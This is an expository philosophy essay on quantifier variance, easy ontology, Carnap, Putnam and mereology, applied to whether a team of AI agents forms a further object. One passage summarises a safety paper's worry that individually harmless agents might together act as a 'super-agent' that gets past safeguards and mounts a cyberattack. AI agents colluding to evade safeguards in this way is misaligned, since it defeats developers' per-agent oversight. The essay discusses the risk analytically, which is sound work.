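# Quantifier variance, easy ontology and the existence of AI collectives

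## What is disputed when someone asks whether an AI collective exists

Quantifier variance and easy ontology are two views about what people are doing when they argue over whether something exists. Philosophers have long argued over whether numbers, tables and social groups exist. Eli Hirsch, who defends quantifier variance, and Amie Thomasson, who defends easy ontology, think, for different reasons, that much of this argument is misplaced. Both draw on Rudolf Carnap, who in 1950 separated questions asked within a language from questions about which language to use. Philosophers call such views deflationary because they take questions about existence to be less deep than they seem.

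AI agents are a new case for this old argument. An AI agent is a program that makes plans and acts on them. Agents are now usually built around a large language model, and developers often run many of them together. An AI collective is a number of interacting AI agents that people speak of as one thing. Someone can use the term without believing that AI collectives exist, just as people who don't believe in ghosts still use the word "ghost". *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists collectives among four routes by which AI might go from human-level ability to superintelligence.

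### Three agents and one program

A shop owner asks three AI agents, a planner, a coder and a checker, for a small program that sorts invoices. The planner breaks the job into steps and sends them to the coder. The coder writes the program and passes it to the checker, which runs it, finds that it misfiles every invoice without a date, and reports the error to the coder. After two more rounds of messages, the shop owner has a working program.

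Two engineers read the same message log and disagree about how many things produced the output. One counts the planner, the coder and the checker. The other counts these three and the team as a fourth. They agree about who sent what to whom, and it is hard to think of a further test that would change either engineer's mind. Disputes in ontology are often like this. Theodore Sider, who takes such disputes seriously, grants in *Ontological Realism* (2009) that the main rival positions all seem consistent and all fit the observations.

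The engineers are arguing over a case of the composition question, the question of when several things together make up one further thing. Peter van Inwagen made it famous in *When Are Objects Parts?* (1987), where he put it as a practical question about what an omnipotent person would have to do to some separate objects to get them to compose something.

On his definition, a thing is the sum of certain things if they are all parts of it and every part of it shares a part with at least one of them. The things make up (he writes "compose") their sum if, in addition, no two of them share a part. The extra condition rules out listing the same material twice, as in a list of a house's bricks and its north half. For the invoice job, the question is whether there is one thing that has the planner, the coder and the checker as parts and has no part wholly outside them.

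### Always, never or sometimes

It is simplest to begin by pretending that the three agents have no parts of their own.

A universalist holds that any two or more things make up a further thing. On this view the invoice job involved seven things: the three agents, the three pairs and the trio. David Lewis, the best-known universalist, argued that no restriction on composition could do what people want it to do, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Composition* quotes his conclusion that "restriction would be gratuitous".

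The main problem with restricting when things make up a further thing is vagueness. Suppose that agents made up a team only while they exchanged messages often enough. If the traffic slowed from a thousand messages a minute to one a year, the team would have to stop existing somewhere along the way. Vagueness is harmless in a word like "tall", because English speakers have never settled how tall someone must be to count as tall. Van Inwagen, who credits the point to Lewis, argues that it is worse when the question is whether something exists. He imagines two one-foot cubes that drift together until they are on the borderline of touching. If touching things make up a further thing, it is unclear whether there is now something larger than a one-foot cube. "Larger than a one-foot cube" is not vague in this case, so the vagueness would have to lie in "there is". Van Inwagen could make sense of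 that only by accepting non-existent objects, which he rejected. Universalists avoid the problem because they hold that the two cubes have a sum whether they touch or not.

A drawback of unrestricted composition is that it implies a very large number of odd objects, such as the sum of the coder and the Eiffel Tower. Lewis replied that people ignore such things in ordinary talk, just as someone who tells the police that a mugger took "all my money" is ignoring the money in the bank.

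The second engineer also learns less from a universalist's yes than it might seem. The sum of the three agents existed before the first message and would have existed if they had never exchanged one, so its existence is not evidence of teamwork. The sum may not even be the team. If the shop owner's supplier replaces the checker with a newer model, most people would say that the team continues, but the sum of the original three does not include the new model. In *The Ontology of Social Groups*, Thomasson gives a group's ability to survive changes of membership as a well-known reason not to identify it with the sum of its members. She adds that the same people can form two groups, such as the deacons of a church and the local business bureau, but have only one sum.

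Nihilists take the other extreme and hold that things never make up a further thing, so only things without parts exist. Sider came to defend this view in 2013. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason is that a theory without composite things is simpler, because it doesn't need the notion of a part and so has one fewer unexplained basic notion. Philosophers dispute how much this kind of simplicity should count.

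If the agents had no parts, the nihilist would count three things and seem to agree with the first engineer. But a real coder has parts: the weights of its model (the numbers fixed by training), a store of earlier messages, the software that calls the model repeatedly, and the chips it runs on. If nothing with parts exists, there is no coder, so the nihilist can't agree with the first engineer about real agents. Sider lists tables, computers and people among the things whose existence nihilists deny. Nihilists accept only partless particles "arranged table-wise", and they would have to treat the coder in the same way.

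The common position that the agents exist and the collective does not is restrictivist, not nihilist, because it holds that some things make up a further thing and others do not. Restrictivism fits common sense, at least at first. Van Inwagen thought it plain that the particles in his body made something up and that he and his two cats did not. He offered no general rule in 1987, but in *Material Beings* (1990) he settled on organicism, the view that things make up a further thing only when their activity constitutes a life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects*, he accepted it as the best answer that lets him exist as a physical thing and avoids its rivals' problems. Organicism doesn't help the first engineer either. It rules out the team, but it also rules out the coder as a thing with parts, unless the coder is alive.

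The first engineer therefore needs some other condition, one that the insides of a single agent meet and the three agents together fail. Van Inwagen's cases give reason to doubt the natural candidate, tightness of connection. He imagines two people shaking hands, then with their fingers locked in paralysis, then with their palms glued together, and finally twin sisters whom a surgeon has joined at the wrist so well that nobody can find the boundary. He thinks the bond brings no new thing into existence in any of these cases. Readers may not share all of these judgements, but software makes the engineer's task harder still, because text passes between the coder's model and the software around it in much the same way as it passes between the coder and the checker.

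Even "part" is less clear for agents than for tables. Two tables do not normally share a leg, but the planner and the coder may be two runs of the same model, on the same chips, reading the same weights. If the weights are a part of each, the two agents overlap. Van Inwagen's definition of composition rules out overlap among the things that make up a whole, so the three agents would not make up their sum even if they have one. If the weights are more like a recipe that both agents follow, the agents do not overlap in this way, but it is no longer obvious what the planner's parts are. Van Inwagen asked his question only about material objects, and admitted that he could not conceive of an object with himself and the colour blue as parts. Anyone who thinks of an agent as a pattern of computation, rather than the machinery that runs it, has to explain what it means for a pattern to have parts.

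### Existence, agency and effects

One question is whether a team exists in addition to the three agents. Another is whether the team is itself an agent that has goals and acts on its view of the world. A third is what the agents bring about when they work together. These questions are different, but people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

A group can exist without being an agent. A bus queue exists if any group does, but nobody thinks it wants anything. Thomasson discusses an argument that Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher of social groups, tentatively finds in the sociologist Max Weber. The argument is that we ordinarily think of groups as able to act, but only individual people can really act, so there are no groups of the everyday sort. Thomasson thinks that someone who doubts that groups have intentions should conclude that talk of such intentions is metaphorical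 or false, not that the groups don't exist.

Researchers in AI safety mostly care about agency. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, start from the worry that several simpler systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose goals and capabilities differ from those of every member. Several agents, each harmless alone, might together get past safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. A developer who examined the agents one at a time would then miss the danger.

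Jørgensen and colleagues give the small example of an actor-critic system, a standard design in machine learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will earn, and the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Neither aims at the reward, but together they behave much like a single agent that does. Jørgensen and colleagues ascribe collective agency to a group when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. The word "form" in their worry suggests composition, but a bare sum of the kind Lewis believed in would not be a cause for concern. Their test concerns behaviour, and someone who doubts that the actor and the critic make up a further thing could run it and get the same predictions. Theorists of group agency dispute whether passing such a test is enough for a group to have goals of its own.

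Whether the invoice program works does not depend on which engineer is right about how many things exist. If it loses a year's invoices, the shop owner has lost them on every view. The same holds for serious incidents, such as the one involving the OpenAI agents' message board in July 2026.

The philosopher Trenton Merricks has a well-known argument that does draw a conclusion about existence from effects. He considers a baseball that breaks a window. The atoms in the ball are enough to break it, so if the ball breaks it as well, the breaking has two complete causes, which is one too many. A baseball would surely cause something if it existed, so Merricks concludes that there are no baseballs. The first engineer could argue in the same way that the three agents are enough to cause whatever the team would cause, so there is no team. Thomasson's reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy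 sets out, is that two causes compete only when they are independent, like two bullets from a firing squad that strike at the same moment. A ball is not independent of its atoms, nor is a team independent of its members, so the reply seems at least as good for teams as for balls. Both sides of this argument accept that the window broke and that the atoms were enough to break it.

### Three deflationary verdicts

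On the question of existence, which is all that the two engineers disagree about, the deflationists give these verdicts.

- Carnap: in a language with rules for the word "team", the rules and the message log answer the question, and anyone who still asks whether teams are real is asking either nothing at all or whether to adopt that way of speaking.
- Hirsch: "there is" can have several meanings, none of which describes reality better than the others, so a universalist and a nihilist can each speak truly in their own language.
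- Thomasson: "exist" has one meaning, and once the agents do what the rules for "team" require, there is a team.

Hirsch and Thomasson disagree about whether anyone in the dispute has made a mistake, though readers often equate their views because both tell the disputants to stop. Hirsch and Warren, in *Quantifier Variance*, describe one possible language in which the nihilist's typical sentences are true and another in which the universalist's are. If each philosopher speaks the language that makes their own sentences true, the two talk past each other and neither is wrong. Thomasson thinks the nihilist about groups is wrong. In *Easy Ontology*, she says that on her view disputed things that pass her tests exist "in the only sense that has sense", and groups pass easily.

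The contrast is less sharp when the disputants speak ordinary English. Hirsch and Warren hold that in English "there are turkeys" is true and "there are trout-turkeys" (objects made of half a trout and half a turkey) is false, so a nihilist who means to speak English often speaks falsely. This is presumably why Sider groups Hirsch with those who think the answer is obvious rather than with those who think the disputants are equivocating. The two engineers are probably speaking ordinary English, so Hirsch would look at how English speakers use sentences about teams, and he might well agree with Thomasson that there is a team. He would still insist that a community could use "there is" in a way that made "there is a team" false, and describe the same facts equally well. Thomasson's case does not need that claim. The Diversity Reading List's description of her book *Ontology Made Easy* presents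 the easy approach as a separate challenge to traditional ontology that stands even if quantifier variance fails.

Hirsch does not think that talk brings things into existence. Hirsch and Warren point out that people invented the concept of a planet without inventing the planets. By the same reasoning, a company that removes the word "collective" from its documents changes its vocabulary but not its agents or anything they form together.

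## Three agents or seven objects: Carnap and Putnam on counting

In 1987 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published a very small version of the engineers' dispute. He imagined a world with three individuals and asked how many objects it contains. Someone who counts only individuals will say three. Someone who accepts mereology, the formal theory of parts and wholes that the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski created in the 1910s, will side with the universalist and say seven. Putnam named the first way of counting after Carnap and the second after the Polish logician. Raatikainen (2001) sets out the example at length in *Putnam, Languages and Worlds* to attack it.

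Let the three individuals be the planner, the coder and the checker, and suppose again that they have no parts. The seven objects are then:

1. the planner
2. the coder
3. the checker
4. the sum of the planner and the coder
5. the sum of the planner and the checker
6. the sum of the coder and the checker
7. the sum of all three

We get seven objects by counting the ways to select from the three agents. Each agent is either in or out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 selections. One is empty and makes up nothing, which leaves 2^3 − 1 = 7. In general, n partless individuals give 2^n − 1 objects, so ten agents would give 1,023.

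Marvan (2016) explains in *Conceptual Relativity Meets Realism in Metaphysics* that anyone who knows one count can work out the other, and that other sentences can be translated between the two languages in the same way. Suppose the coder runs in Dublin and the checker in Oslo. A speaker of the seven-object language can say that something is partly in Dublin and partly in Oslo. A speaker of the three-object language denies this but says that one agent is in Dublin and a different one is in Oslo. Both speakers would look for the same machines in the same places.

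The two speakers agree about the bill too. If each agent uses $10 of computing, both expect the job to cost $30. Adding up the costs of all seven objects would give $120, because each agent belongs to four of them, but anyone who understands the seven-object language knows that this sum counts each agent's computing four times. Both speakers also expect the checker to find the same error in the invoices.

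Marvan calls such descriptions cognitively equivalent, meaning that they describe the same state of affairs and are equally good at predicting and explaining. For this, the two languages must be about the same three agents as well as convertible into each other. Convertibility alone isn't enough, because logicians can sometimes convert between a theory about genetics and one about numbers.

### Carnap's frameworks

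Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to ask which count is really right, and thought Carnap would have agreed. *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (Carnap 1950) is mainly about numbers, properties and other abstract things. Empiricists, who hold that knowledge of the world comes from experience, were suspicious of them, but physicists could hardly work without numbers. Carnap wanted to show that an empiricist could talk about numbers without abandoning empiricism.

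Carnap first considers how people begin to talk about a new kind of thing. They add new expressions to their language, with rules for using them, and he calls the result a linguistic framework. The two essential additions are a general term and variables. A general term such as "number" lets people say that five is a number, and variables, such as the "n" in "there is an n such that", let them make general statements about numbers.

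Questions asked within a framework are internal questions. We answer some of them by observation, such as whether there is a white piece of paper on my desk, and others by logic alone, such as whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred. "Are there numbers?" is also easy to answer as an internal question. Five is a number, so there are numbers. Carnap thought this was so obvious that philosophers who argued about whether numbers exist must have meant something else.

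Carnap took philosophers who ask whether numbers exist to be asking an external question, about whether the whole system of numbers is real. He objected that in science, calling something real means that it has a place in the system, so this idea of reality can't apply to the system itself. He imagined one philosopher who believes in numbers and another who doesn't, and could think of no possible evidence that both would accept as relevant. Until they named some, he would treat their question as a pseudo-question, one that looks factual but has no factual content.

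The only sensible question left about the framework as a whole is whether to use it. Carnap judges a framework by how efficient, fruitful and simple it is for its users' purpose, and these are matters of degree. His example from physics is the choice of numbers for giving positions in space. Every measurement yields a fraction, so no experiment could conflict with a physics that used only fractions. But the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 has length √2, which is not a fraction. Convenience gives physicists a good reason to use such numbers, because without them they would have to give up ordinary geometry.

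Carnap held that the success of ordinary talk about tables and stones makes it advisable to go on talking that way, but he denied that this success confirms the reality of the world of things.

### "Is there a collective here?"

Suppose the two engineers agree to add the word "collective" to their reports. Under their rule, agents form a collective when they work on the same job and messages link each of them to all the others, directly or through other members. "Is there a collective here?" is now an internal question, and the engineers can answer it by checking the log. The planner wrote to the coder, and the coder and the checker wrote to each other, so the three form a collective.

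Claims about collectives can still be false under the rule. If the shop owner had also started a translator on the same job, but it never sent or received a message, an engineer who reported a collective of four would be wrong. Carnap allows for such mistakes when he describes a myth as a false internal statement. People who accept talk of things can still ask whether there are centaurs and conclude that there are none.

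A framework of this kind can even be empty. If no AI agents had ever exchanged messages, the engineers could adopt their rule and truly say that there are no collectives. Numbers are different, because according to Carnap their existence follows from the rules alone.

The engineers might have chosen another rule, under which any two or more agents form a collective. Then the translator would belong to a collective of four, and nobody would need to check the log to know this. Someone who used the first rule and someone who used the second would give different answers about the translator while agreeing about everything it did.

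Suppose one engineer accepts the rule, reads the log, agrees that the answer is yes, and then asks, "But are there *really* collectives?" Carnap distinguishes three things someone might mean by asking whether there are really space-time points, and each has a counterpart in the engineer's question.

- The engineer may be asking the internal question again, and the log has answered it.
- The engineer may be asking whether to adopt the word. That calls for a decision, and a decision can be wise or foolish but not true or false.
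- The engineer may be asking whether experience makes the word useful. That is a factual question, but the answer is a matter of degree. A maintenance team with logs from forty agents may find the word very handy, while a billing department that charges for each agent may have no use for it.

If the engineer means none of these, then on Carnap's view the question has no content until the engineer says what would count as evidence for an answer.

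Readers sometimes take Carnap to mean that people bring things into existence when they adopt a framework. Eklund (2013), in *Carnap's Metaontology*, argues against this reading. He finds it closer to the text to interpret a framework as a fragment of a language. Adopting one then doesn't create things, just as inventing the concept of a planet didn't create the planets. Scholars still disagree about how to read Carnap, and Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, disputes Eklund's account of what a framework is.

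Suppose the engineers adopt their rule on a Friday and apply it to a job that finished the Monday before. By the rule, the agents formed a collective on that Monday, when neither engineer had a word for one. So even in the engineers' new language, the collective came into existence when the agents exchanged their messages, not when the engineers adopted the language.

### Quine's objection

W. V. Quine, a Harvard philosopher who said that nobody had influenced him more than Carnap, replied in *On Carnap's Views on Ontology* (1951). He raises two objections, and the second is more serious.

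The first is about notation. "Are there numbers?" looks like a special sort of question if a language reserves certain variables for numbers. But a language can use the same variables for everything, and then "Are there numbers?" is the same sort of question as "Are there prime numbers above a hundred?" English uses the same "there is" for everything, so "Are there collectives?" has the same form as "Are there agents that check code?" Quine thought nothing important could depend on how many styles of variable a language uses. He added that Carnap did not need the distinction between the two sorts of question anyway.

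Carnap needed a distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which also depend on what the world is like. Without it, he can't say that adopting a rule is a choice about language while reading the log is a way of finding out about the world. Quine denied that a proper line separates the two kinds of truth. He argued that observations test a whole body of theory at once, and that when a prediction fails, scientists may revise a report, a law or what they used to call a definition. He agreed that accepting an ontology is a matter of choosing a convenient scheme, but only "if the same be conceded for every scientific hypothesis".

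Putnam's example from physics makes the worry concrete, although he used it for an objection of his own. Before Einstein, physicists took it to be true by definition that kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed. Einstein's theory adds further terms, which are tiny at low speeds (at a tenth of the speed of light they add less than 1 per cent). According to Putnam (2014), in *Two Interesting Comments*, physicists found that the quantity they had been talking about had never equalled the old formula, so a statement they had thought true by definition was false. They had not started using the phrase for a different quantity. Unlike Quine, Putnam thought that talk of a change in meaning makes sense, but he thought it was the wrong description of this case.

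The same could happen to the engineers. Under their rule, messages link the members of a collective. Suppose they find three agents that never message each other but read and edit one shared file, dividing up the work and catching each other's errors just as the invoice agents did. The engineers would probably drop the requirement about messages. As Quine would expect, it is hard to see what would settle whether they had changed the meaning of "collective" or learned that collectives can do without messages.

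Eklund gives the best reply to Quine. Carnap has three categories of question, not two: internal questions, practical questions about which framework to use, and pseudo-questions that are supposed to be factual but prior to any framework. If Quine is right, the line between the first two is blurred, but this does not make the pseudo-questions legitimate. Someone who asks whether there are collectives, but does not want an answer in English or any other language, is still asking a pseudo-question even if there is no sharp line between definitions and discoveries. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, likewise argues that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched.

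This reply saves less of Carnap's position than he wanted. Eklund points out that ontologists would strenuously deny that they are asking for an answer outside all language. The engineers aren't asking for one either. They disagree, in plain English, about whether there is a fourth thing, and Carnap's argument does not show that they are talking nonsense. But he can fairly demand that each be able to say what would count for or against the fourth thing.

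Quine's objection also changes what they can offer as an answer. If talk of collectives became part of the simplest good theory of how AI agents behave, Carnap would call that a reason to talk that way, while Quine would call it a reason to believe that collectives exist, the same kind of reason physicists have for believing in electrons. Quine's position seems stronger, because Carnap needs a sharp line between adopting a rule and accepting a claim, and the shared-file case suggests that working engineers could not always find one.

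Eklund raises a further difficulty, taken from the philosopher Cian Dorr. A version of English in which nobody can refer to anything beyond a certain distance from Earth might be convenient for farmers, but it would leave out most of the universe. The existence of such a language wouldn't show that there are no distant galaxies. A universalist can say that the three-object language likewise leaves out four objects. Carnap could answer that the extra sentences of the seven-object language are analytic and so carry no information about the world, but that answer relies on the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked. The conversion between the two languages does show that the three-object speaker misses nothing about what the agents did or will do. That is all the engineers need, but it won't persuade a universalist that nothing is missing.

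### Where Putnam goes further

Carnap drew no conclusion about what reality is like. He rejected both the claim that the world of things is real and the claim that it is unreal as pseudo-statements. Putnam, by contrast, argued against metaphysical realism, the view that there is exactly one true and complete description of a world that comes already divided into objects. A realist might say that the world is like dough, which people cut up in different ways. Putnam asked what the parts of the dough are. Anyone who answers with a list of seven has already taken the Polish logician's side. Putnam concluded that "object" and "exist" have many uses and no single absolute meaning, a view he called conceptual relativity.

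Putnam held that "there are three objects" and "there are seven objects" can both be correct, even though they seem to conflict. This goes further than the familiar point that people can describe one thing in several ways. An engineer can describe the coder as a program or as currents in a chip, and those descriptions don't seem to conflict. But once someone has chosen a way of counting, Putnam wrote, "the answer does not thereby become a matter of convention", so in the three-object language it would be a mistake to say that there are four.

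Raatikainen objects that Putnam confuses languages with theories. A language supplies words such as "part" and "sum". The claim that any two things have a sum distinct from each of them is a further postulate, which someone using the same words can deny. Both engineers, for instance, understand "the three agents make up a fourth thing", but one rejects it. This is a good objection to Putnam's loose talk of choosing a language. It is less damaging to Carnap, whose frameworks include rules for accepting and rejecting statements as well as words, so he could count the postulate among those rules. But then someone has to decide whether the postulate is a rule of meaning or a claim about the world, and Quine thought nobody could do that in a principled way. Raatikainen replies that in formal languages of the kind Putnam had in mind, the line between a language and a theory is perfectly clear.

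Marvan reports that van Inwagen found Putnam's view incredible, because if people could settle by convention that sums exist, they could also settle by convention that there is a golden mountain. The comparison is not quite fair, because a golden mountain would make a difference to what people find, and the sum of the planner and the coder does not. Still, it shows how odd it sounds to say that what exists depends on a convention. Putnam later withdrew part of his position, and by the end of his life he accepted that the world does not depend on minds and that some truths may be beyond anyone's power to check. He kept only the claim that more than one description of the world can be correct.

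Marvan thinks that sums are a weak example even of that, because they look like optional additions to an already complete description, and that physics offers better examples. Physicists can sometimes rewrite a model that contains only fermions (the class of particles that includes neutrons and quarks) as one that contains only bosons (the class that includes photons). Very different things exist according to each model, but both fit all the same observations.

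Putnam also refused to say that the two speakers mean different things by "object". He compared their case to the sentence "There is too much coffee on the table", which may be about full mugs, a spill or bags of beans, although "coffee" does not need a separate dictionary entry for each. In his view, the two speakers share one notion of an object but use it differently. Hirsch, who is otherwise close to Putnam, says that they do mean different things, but by "there is".

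## The dispute over tables: Hirsch's quantifier variance

Hirsch develops quantifier variance mainly through disputes about how physical objects last through time, but he also applies it to the composition question. Suppose three people look at a dining table and agree about every particle in the room. A universalist says there is a table, and also an object made of the table and the Moon. A nihilist says there are only particles arranged table-wise. Someone who has never studied philosophy says there is a table but no table-Moon. Hirsch thinks all three might be speaking truly, because each might mean something different by "there is".

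Hirsch's view resembles Carnap's, but Hirsch (2009) names three differences in *Ontology and Alternative Languages*. He is a firm realist who thinks most things exist whether or not anyone knows or talks about them. He finds it unclear why Carnap thought ontological questions come down to a choice of language, so he offers his own test for whether a question does, and not every ontological question passes it. He also wants to defend common sense, which does not seem to have concerned Carnap.

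### Two theses about "there is"

It is trivial that "there is" could have meant something else, such as "is green". Hirsch and Warren are interested only in expressions that have the same logical role as "there is", which they describe with two rules. The first is that "There is an agent" follows from "The coder is an agent". The second is that any conclusion that follows from "The coder is an agent" also follows from "There is an agent", provided that the conclusion doesn't mention the coder and nothing else is assumed about the coder in reaching it.

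The modest thesis is that many possible languages have an expression that obeys these rules, and that these expressions don't all mean the same thing. Anyone who translated one language's "there is" by another's would often have to suppose that speakers of the first language constantly say false things for no reason. Hirsch and Warren stress that an ontologist can accept this much, and they count Sider as someone who does, although he thinks one of the languages is better than the rest. Other critics reject even the modest thesis because they think two expressions that obey the same rules can't differ in meaning.

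The strong thesis adds that when two such languages are equivalent, neither is closer to reality. Two languages are equivalent if every sentence of each is true in exactly the same possible situations as some sentence of the other. A language may still be better than another if it can describe situations that the other can't, and people may have practical reasons for preferring one of two equivalent languages.

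Eklund points out in a review of Hirsch's collected essays, *Quantifier Variance and Realism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that neither thesis implies that actual philosophers are talking past each other. Someone could believe that the universalist and the nihilist speak different languages but that one of the languages is better. It is also possible to believe that no language is best, but that the two philosophers speak the same language and one of them is wrong. Hirsch therefore needs a separate argument to show that their dispute is verbal.

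### How to tell that a dispute is verbal

Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, starts with an acquaintance who insisted that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. Everyone else he asked disagreed. The dispute is obviously about words, but explaining why is harder. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued that what people mean depends partly on how their community uses words. If he is right, the acquaintance was speaking ordinary English and said something false, so we can't explain the dispute by saying that her claim was true in her own private language. Hirsch avoids this problem by imagining a whole community that talks as she does. In that community, "cup" means any drinking vessel, and "A glass is a cup" is true.

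His test generalises this:

1. For each side of the dispute, imagine a community in which everyone talks as that side does and which is otherwise as much like the real one as possible.
2. Interpret each community by the principle of charity. Other things being equal, an interpretation is better the more it makes what people say come out true, or at least reasonable.
3. Pair each sentence that the other community accepts with a sentence of one's own that is true in the same possible situations.
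4. Ask whether each side, having done this, ought to conclude that the other speaks truly in its own language. If so, the dispute is verbal.

In applying charity, Hirsch gives special weight to the presumptions that people are generally right about what they see in front of them and that they don't often make simple conceptual mistakes. If the cup community meant by "cup" what other English speakers mean, its members would be wrong every time they pointed at a glass and called it a cup, which is hard to believe.

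A third kind of charity concerns the claims people would take back. A friend of Hirsch's says that a ball thrown into the air hits the ground much faster than it left the hand. Members of a community that agreed with the friend would change their minds if someone showed them the right experiments, and a charitable interpreter has to treat that change as a correction. The community would therefore not be speaking a different language, so the dispute about the ball is not verbal.

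For the same reason, Hirsch applies his test to ontology only when all the arguments have been made and neither side would change its mind. He takes the idea of such a stage from Lewis, but Lewis thought one side would still be mistaken about the facts, whereas Hirsch thinks each side is speaking truly. In the same Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece, Eklund notes that current debates may not have reached this stage, even if nobody expects to settle them soon.

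An interpretation of the other side's language must be plausible as well as make their sentences true. In the Middle Ages many Jews pretended to be Christians to escape persecution. Hirsch imagines that, to avoid lying, they adopt a secret language in which "That man is damned" means that the man is damned according to Christianity. They could then say what Christians say and believe it. But no Jew could seriously think that this is what the Christians mean. Christians who call a man damned treat him differently, and the two religions disagree about what experiences people will have. Universalists and nihilists, by contrast, use tables in the same way and expect the same experiences.

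### Three languages for one invoice job

Suppose again that the planner, the coder and the checker have no parts, and add the translator that never sent or received a message. The restrictivist in this example follows the engineers' rule about messages and holds that agents make up a further thing only when messages link them. Consider the sentences "The planner, the coder and the checker make up something" and "The coder and the translator make up something".

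| Language | When is it true that the planner, the coder and the checker make up something? | When is it true that the coder and the translator make up something? |
|---|---|---|
| Universalist | Whenever the three exist | Whenever the two exist |
| Restrictivist | Whenever the three exist and messages link them | Whenever the two exist and messages link them |
| Nihilist | Never | Never |

For the actual job, the universalist accepts both sentences, the restrictivist accepts only the first and the nihilist accepts neither. But the table describes only agents and messages, and nobody disputes those facts, so each side can use it to work out what the others will say in each case.

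Hirsch regards this as the simplest kind of verbal dispute. One side treats the disputed sentence as equivalent to one that everybody accepts, and the other treats it as equivalent to one that everybody rejects. The universalist takes "The three agents make up something" to be equivalent to "The three agents exist", while the nihilist takes it to be equivalent to "The three agents are one agent".

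The nihilist can translate the other languages by plural paraphrase. "There is a team that wrote the program" becomes "There are some agents that messaged one another and together wrote the program". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification*, philosophers have used plural language like this to avoid commitment to complex objects. A second method is to say what would be true if universalism were true. Hirsch thinks that this method depends on the first. On the assumption of universalism, there is something that wrote the program, but only because some agents in fact wrote it together.

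Translation is easier in the other direction. The universalist can take the nihilist's "there is" to mean "there is a partless thing", and the restrictivist's to mean "there is a thing that is partless or whose parts are linked by messages". These limits are part of what the speakers' words mean, whereas the limit on the mugging victim's "all my money" depends on the occasion. The victim would drop that limit if someone asked about the bank, but a nihilist never admits that there is a team as well, however hard the universalist presses. The restrictivist needs this method to translate the nihilist and the earlier one to translate the universalist.

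The three languages also give different totals. With four agents, the nihilist counts four things and the universalist counts 2^4 − 1 = 15. The restrictivist counts seven: the four agents, the planner with the coder, the coder with the checker, and the trio. The planner and the checker don't count as a pair because they never wrote to each other directly. The nihilist can translate the universalist's "There are exactly fifteen things" as "There are exactly four things". The restrictivist's "There are exactly seven things" needs a longer translation, because it would also be true of seven agents that never exchanged a message, and of several other arrangements. The nihilist would have to list all of these arrangements, but could describe each one in terms of agents and messages.

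Hirsch's argument suits tables better than teams in one respect, because he restricts his claim to highly visible physical objects and relies heavily on the presumption that people are right about what they see. The two engineers read a log and report the same messages. McGrath (2008), in *Conciliatory Metaontology and the Vindication of Common Sense*, observes that the case for a verbal dispute is harder to make when both sides give the same perceptual reports. For teams, that case rests mostly on the presumption against simple conceptual mistakes. The universalist finds it obvious that three agents have a sum, and the nihilist finds it obvious that they don't. If their dispute is verbal, neither has to suppose that the other can't grasp something so simple.

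### Where the pairing is hard

Some sentences are hard to paraphrase using plurals. A universalist might say, "Some teams exchange messages only with one another." In the nihilist's language each team is "some agents", so the nihilist has to talk about several lots of agents at once, and ordinary plurals don't obviously allow this. In *Plurals and Simples* (2004), Gabriel Uzquiano examines whether plural language is enough to paraphrase all ordinary talk of composite things. The problem is easier for a nihilist who believes in sets, because they can speak of a set whose members are sets of agents. Hirsch assumes throughout that all sides can use sets, or properties, in this way.

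Philosophers also dispute how the translation should work. Universalists can explain why "The team is fast" is true by saying that "the team" refers to something fast, but nihilists can't, because they think "the team" refers to nothing. Hirsch replies that translation starts with whole sentences. Once nihilists know in which situations the universalist's sentences are true, they can say that "the team" works in that language *as if* it referred to something. Hawthorne (2009), in *Metametaphysics*, thinks this reverses the order of explanation. On his view, if the best explanation of a sentence's truth starts from what its words refer to, that is a reason to prefer the more generous ontology. Belleri, in *Ontological Disagreements, Reference, and Charity*, also objects to leaving reference out, arguing that this makes Hirsch's portrayal of the disputants uncharitable.

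Hirsch and Warren have since made the objection less pressing. In *Quantifier Variance and the Demand for a Semantics* (2019), they argue that a nihilist can explain the universalist's language in the standard way, word by word, through a complicated use of set theory. This won't help a nihilist who rejects sets as well as tables.

McGrath's objection applies even if every sentence has a partner. He considers someone who believes in tables and follows Hirsch's advice on interpreting people who believe only in partless things and living ones. On this interpretation, nothing those people say is about a table. Their "there is" does not range over tables, and their names and uses of "that" do not refer to them. They can say that some particles arranged table-wise are brown, but if a table is not identical to its particles, they have not said of any table that it is brown. McGrath thinks that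 charity should include a presumption that people can express plain facts in front of their eyes, and Hirsch's interpretation violates that presumption.

McGrath adds that Hirsch imagines the wrong communities. In Hirsch's version, people glance at a table and casually report that there is none. Real philosophers who deny that there are tables do so only after a long argument, and they keep using tables in daily life. If a whole community denied tables for philosophical reasons, we would naturally suppose that its members spoke English and had been misled by a tempting argument. McGrath concludes that by Hirsch's own test the dispute about composition is probably not verbal.

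The point about communities seems right, and Hirsch partly concedes it. He allows that philosophers never talk quite like the people he imagines and that their dispute may in some sense not be verbal. The point about missing facts is less convincing. It assumes that "There is a table" and "Some particles are arranged table-wise" report different facts, although they are true in exactly the same situations. Someone who accepts Hirsch's strong thesis will see no reason to grant that. So McGrath weakens the claim that real ontologists talk past each other more than the claim that their languages are equally good.

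Matter without smallest parts is a harder case, because the pairing itself fails. Suppose that every part of a table has smaller parts, without end. Philosophers call such matter gunk. Nihilists believe only in partless things, so they would have to say that a world of gunk contains no material objects. They can't appeal to particles arranged table-wise either, because there are no partless particles to arrange. A universalist could say that one such world contains a table and that another contains only a chair, but the nihilist would have to describe both in the same way. So no sentence of the nihilist's would be true in just those situations in which the universalist's "There is a table" is true.

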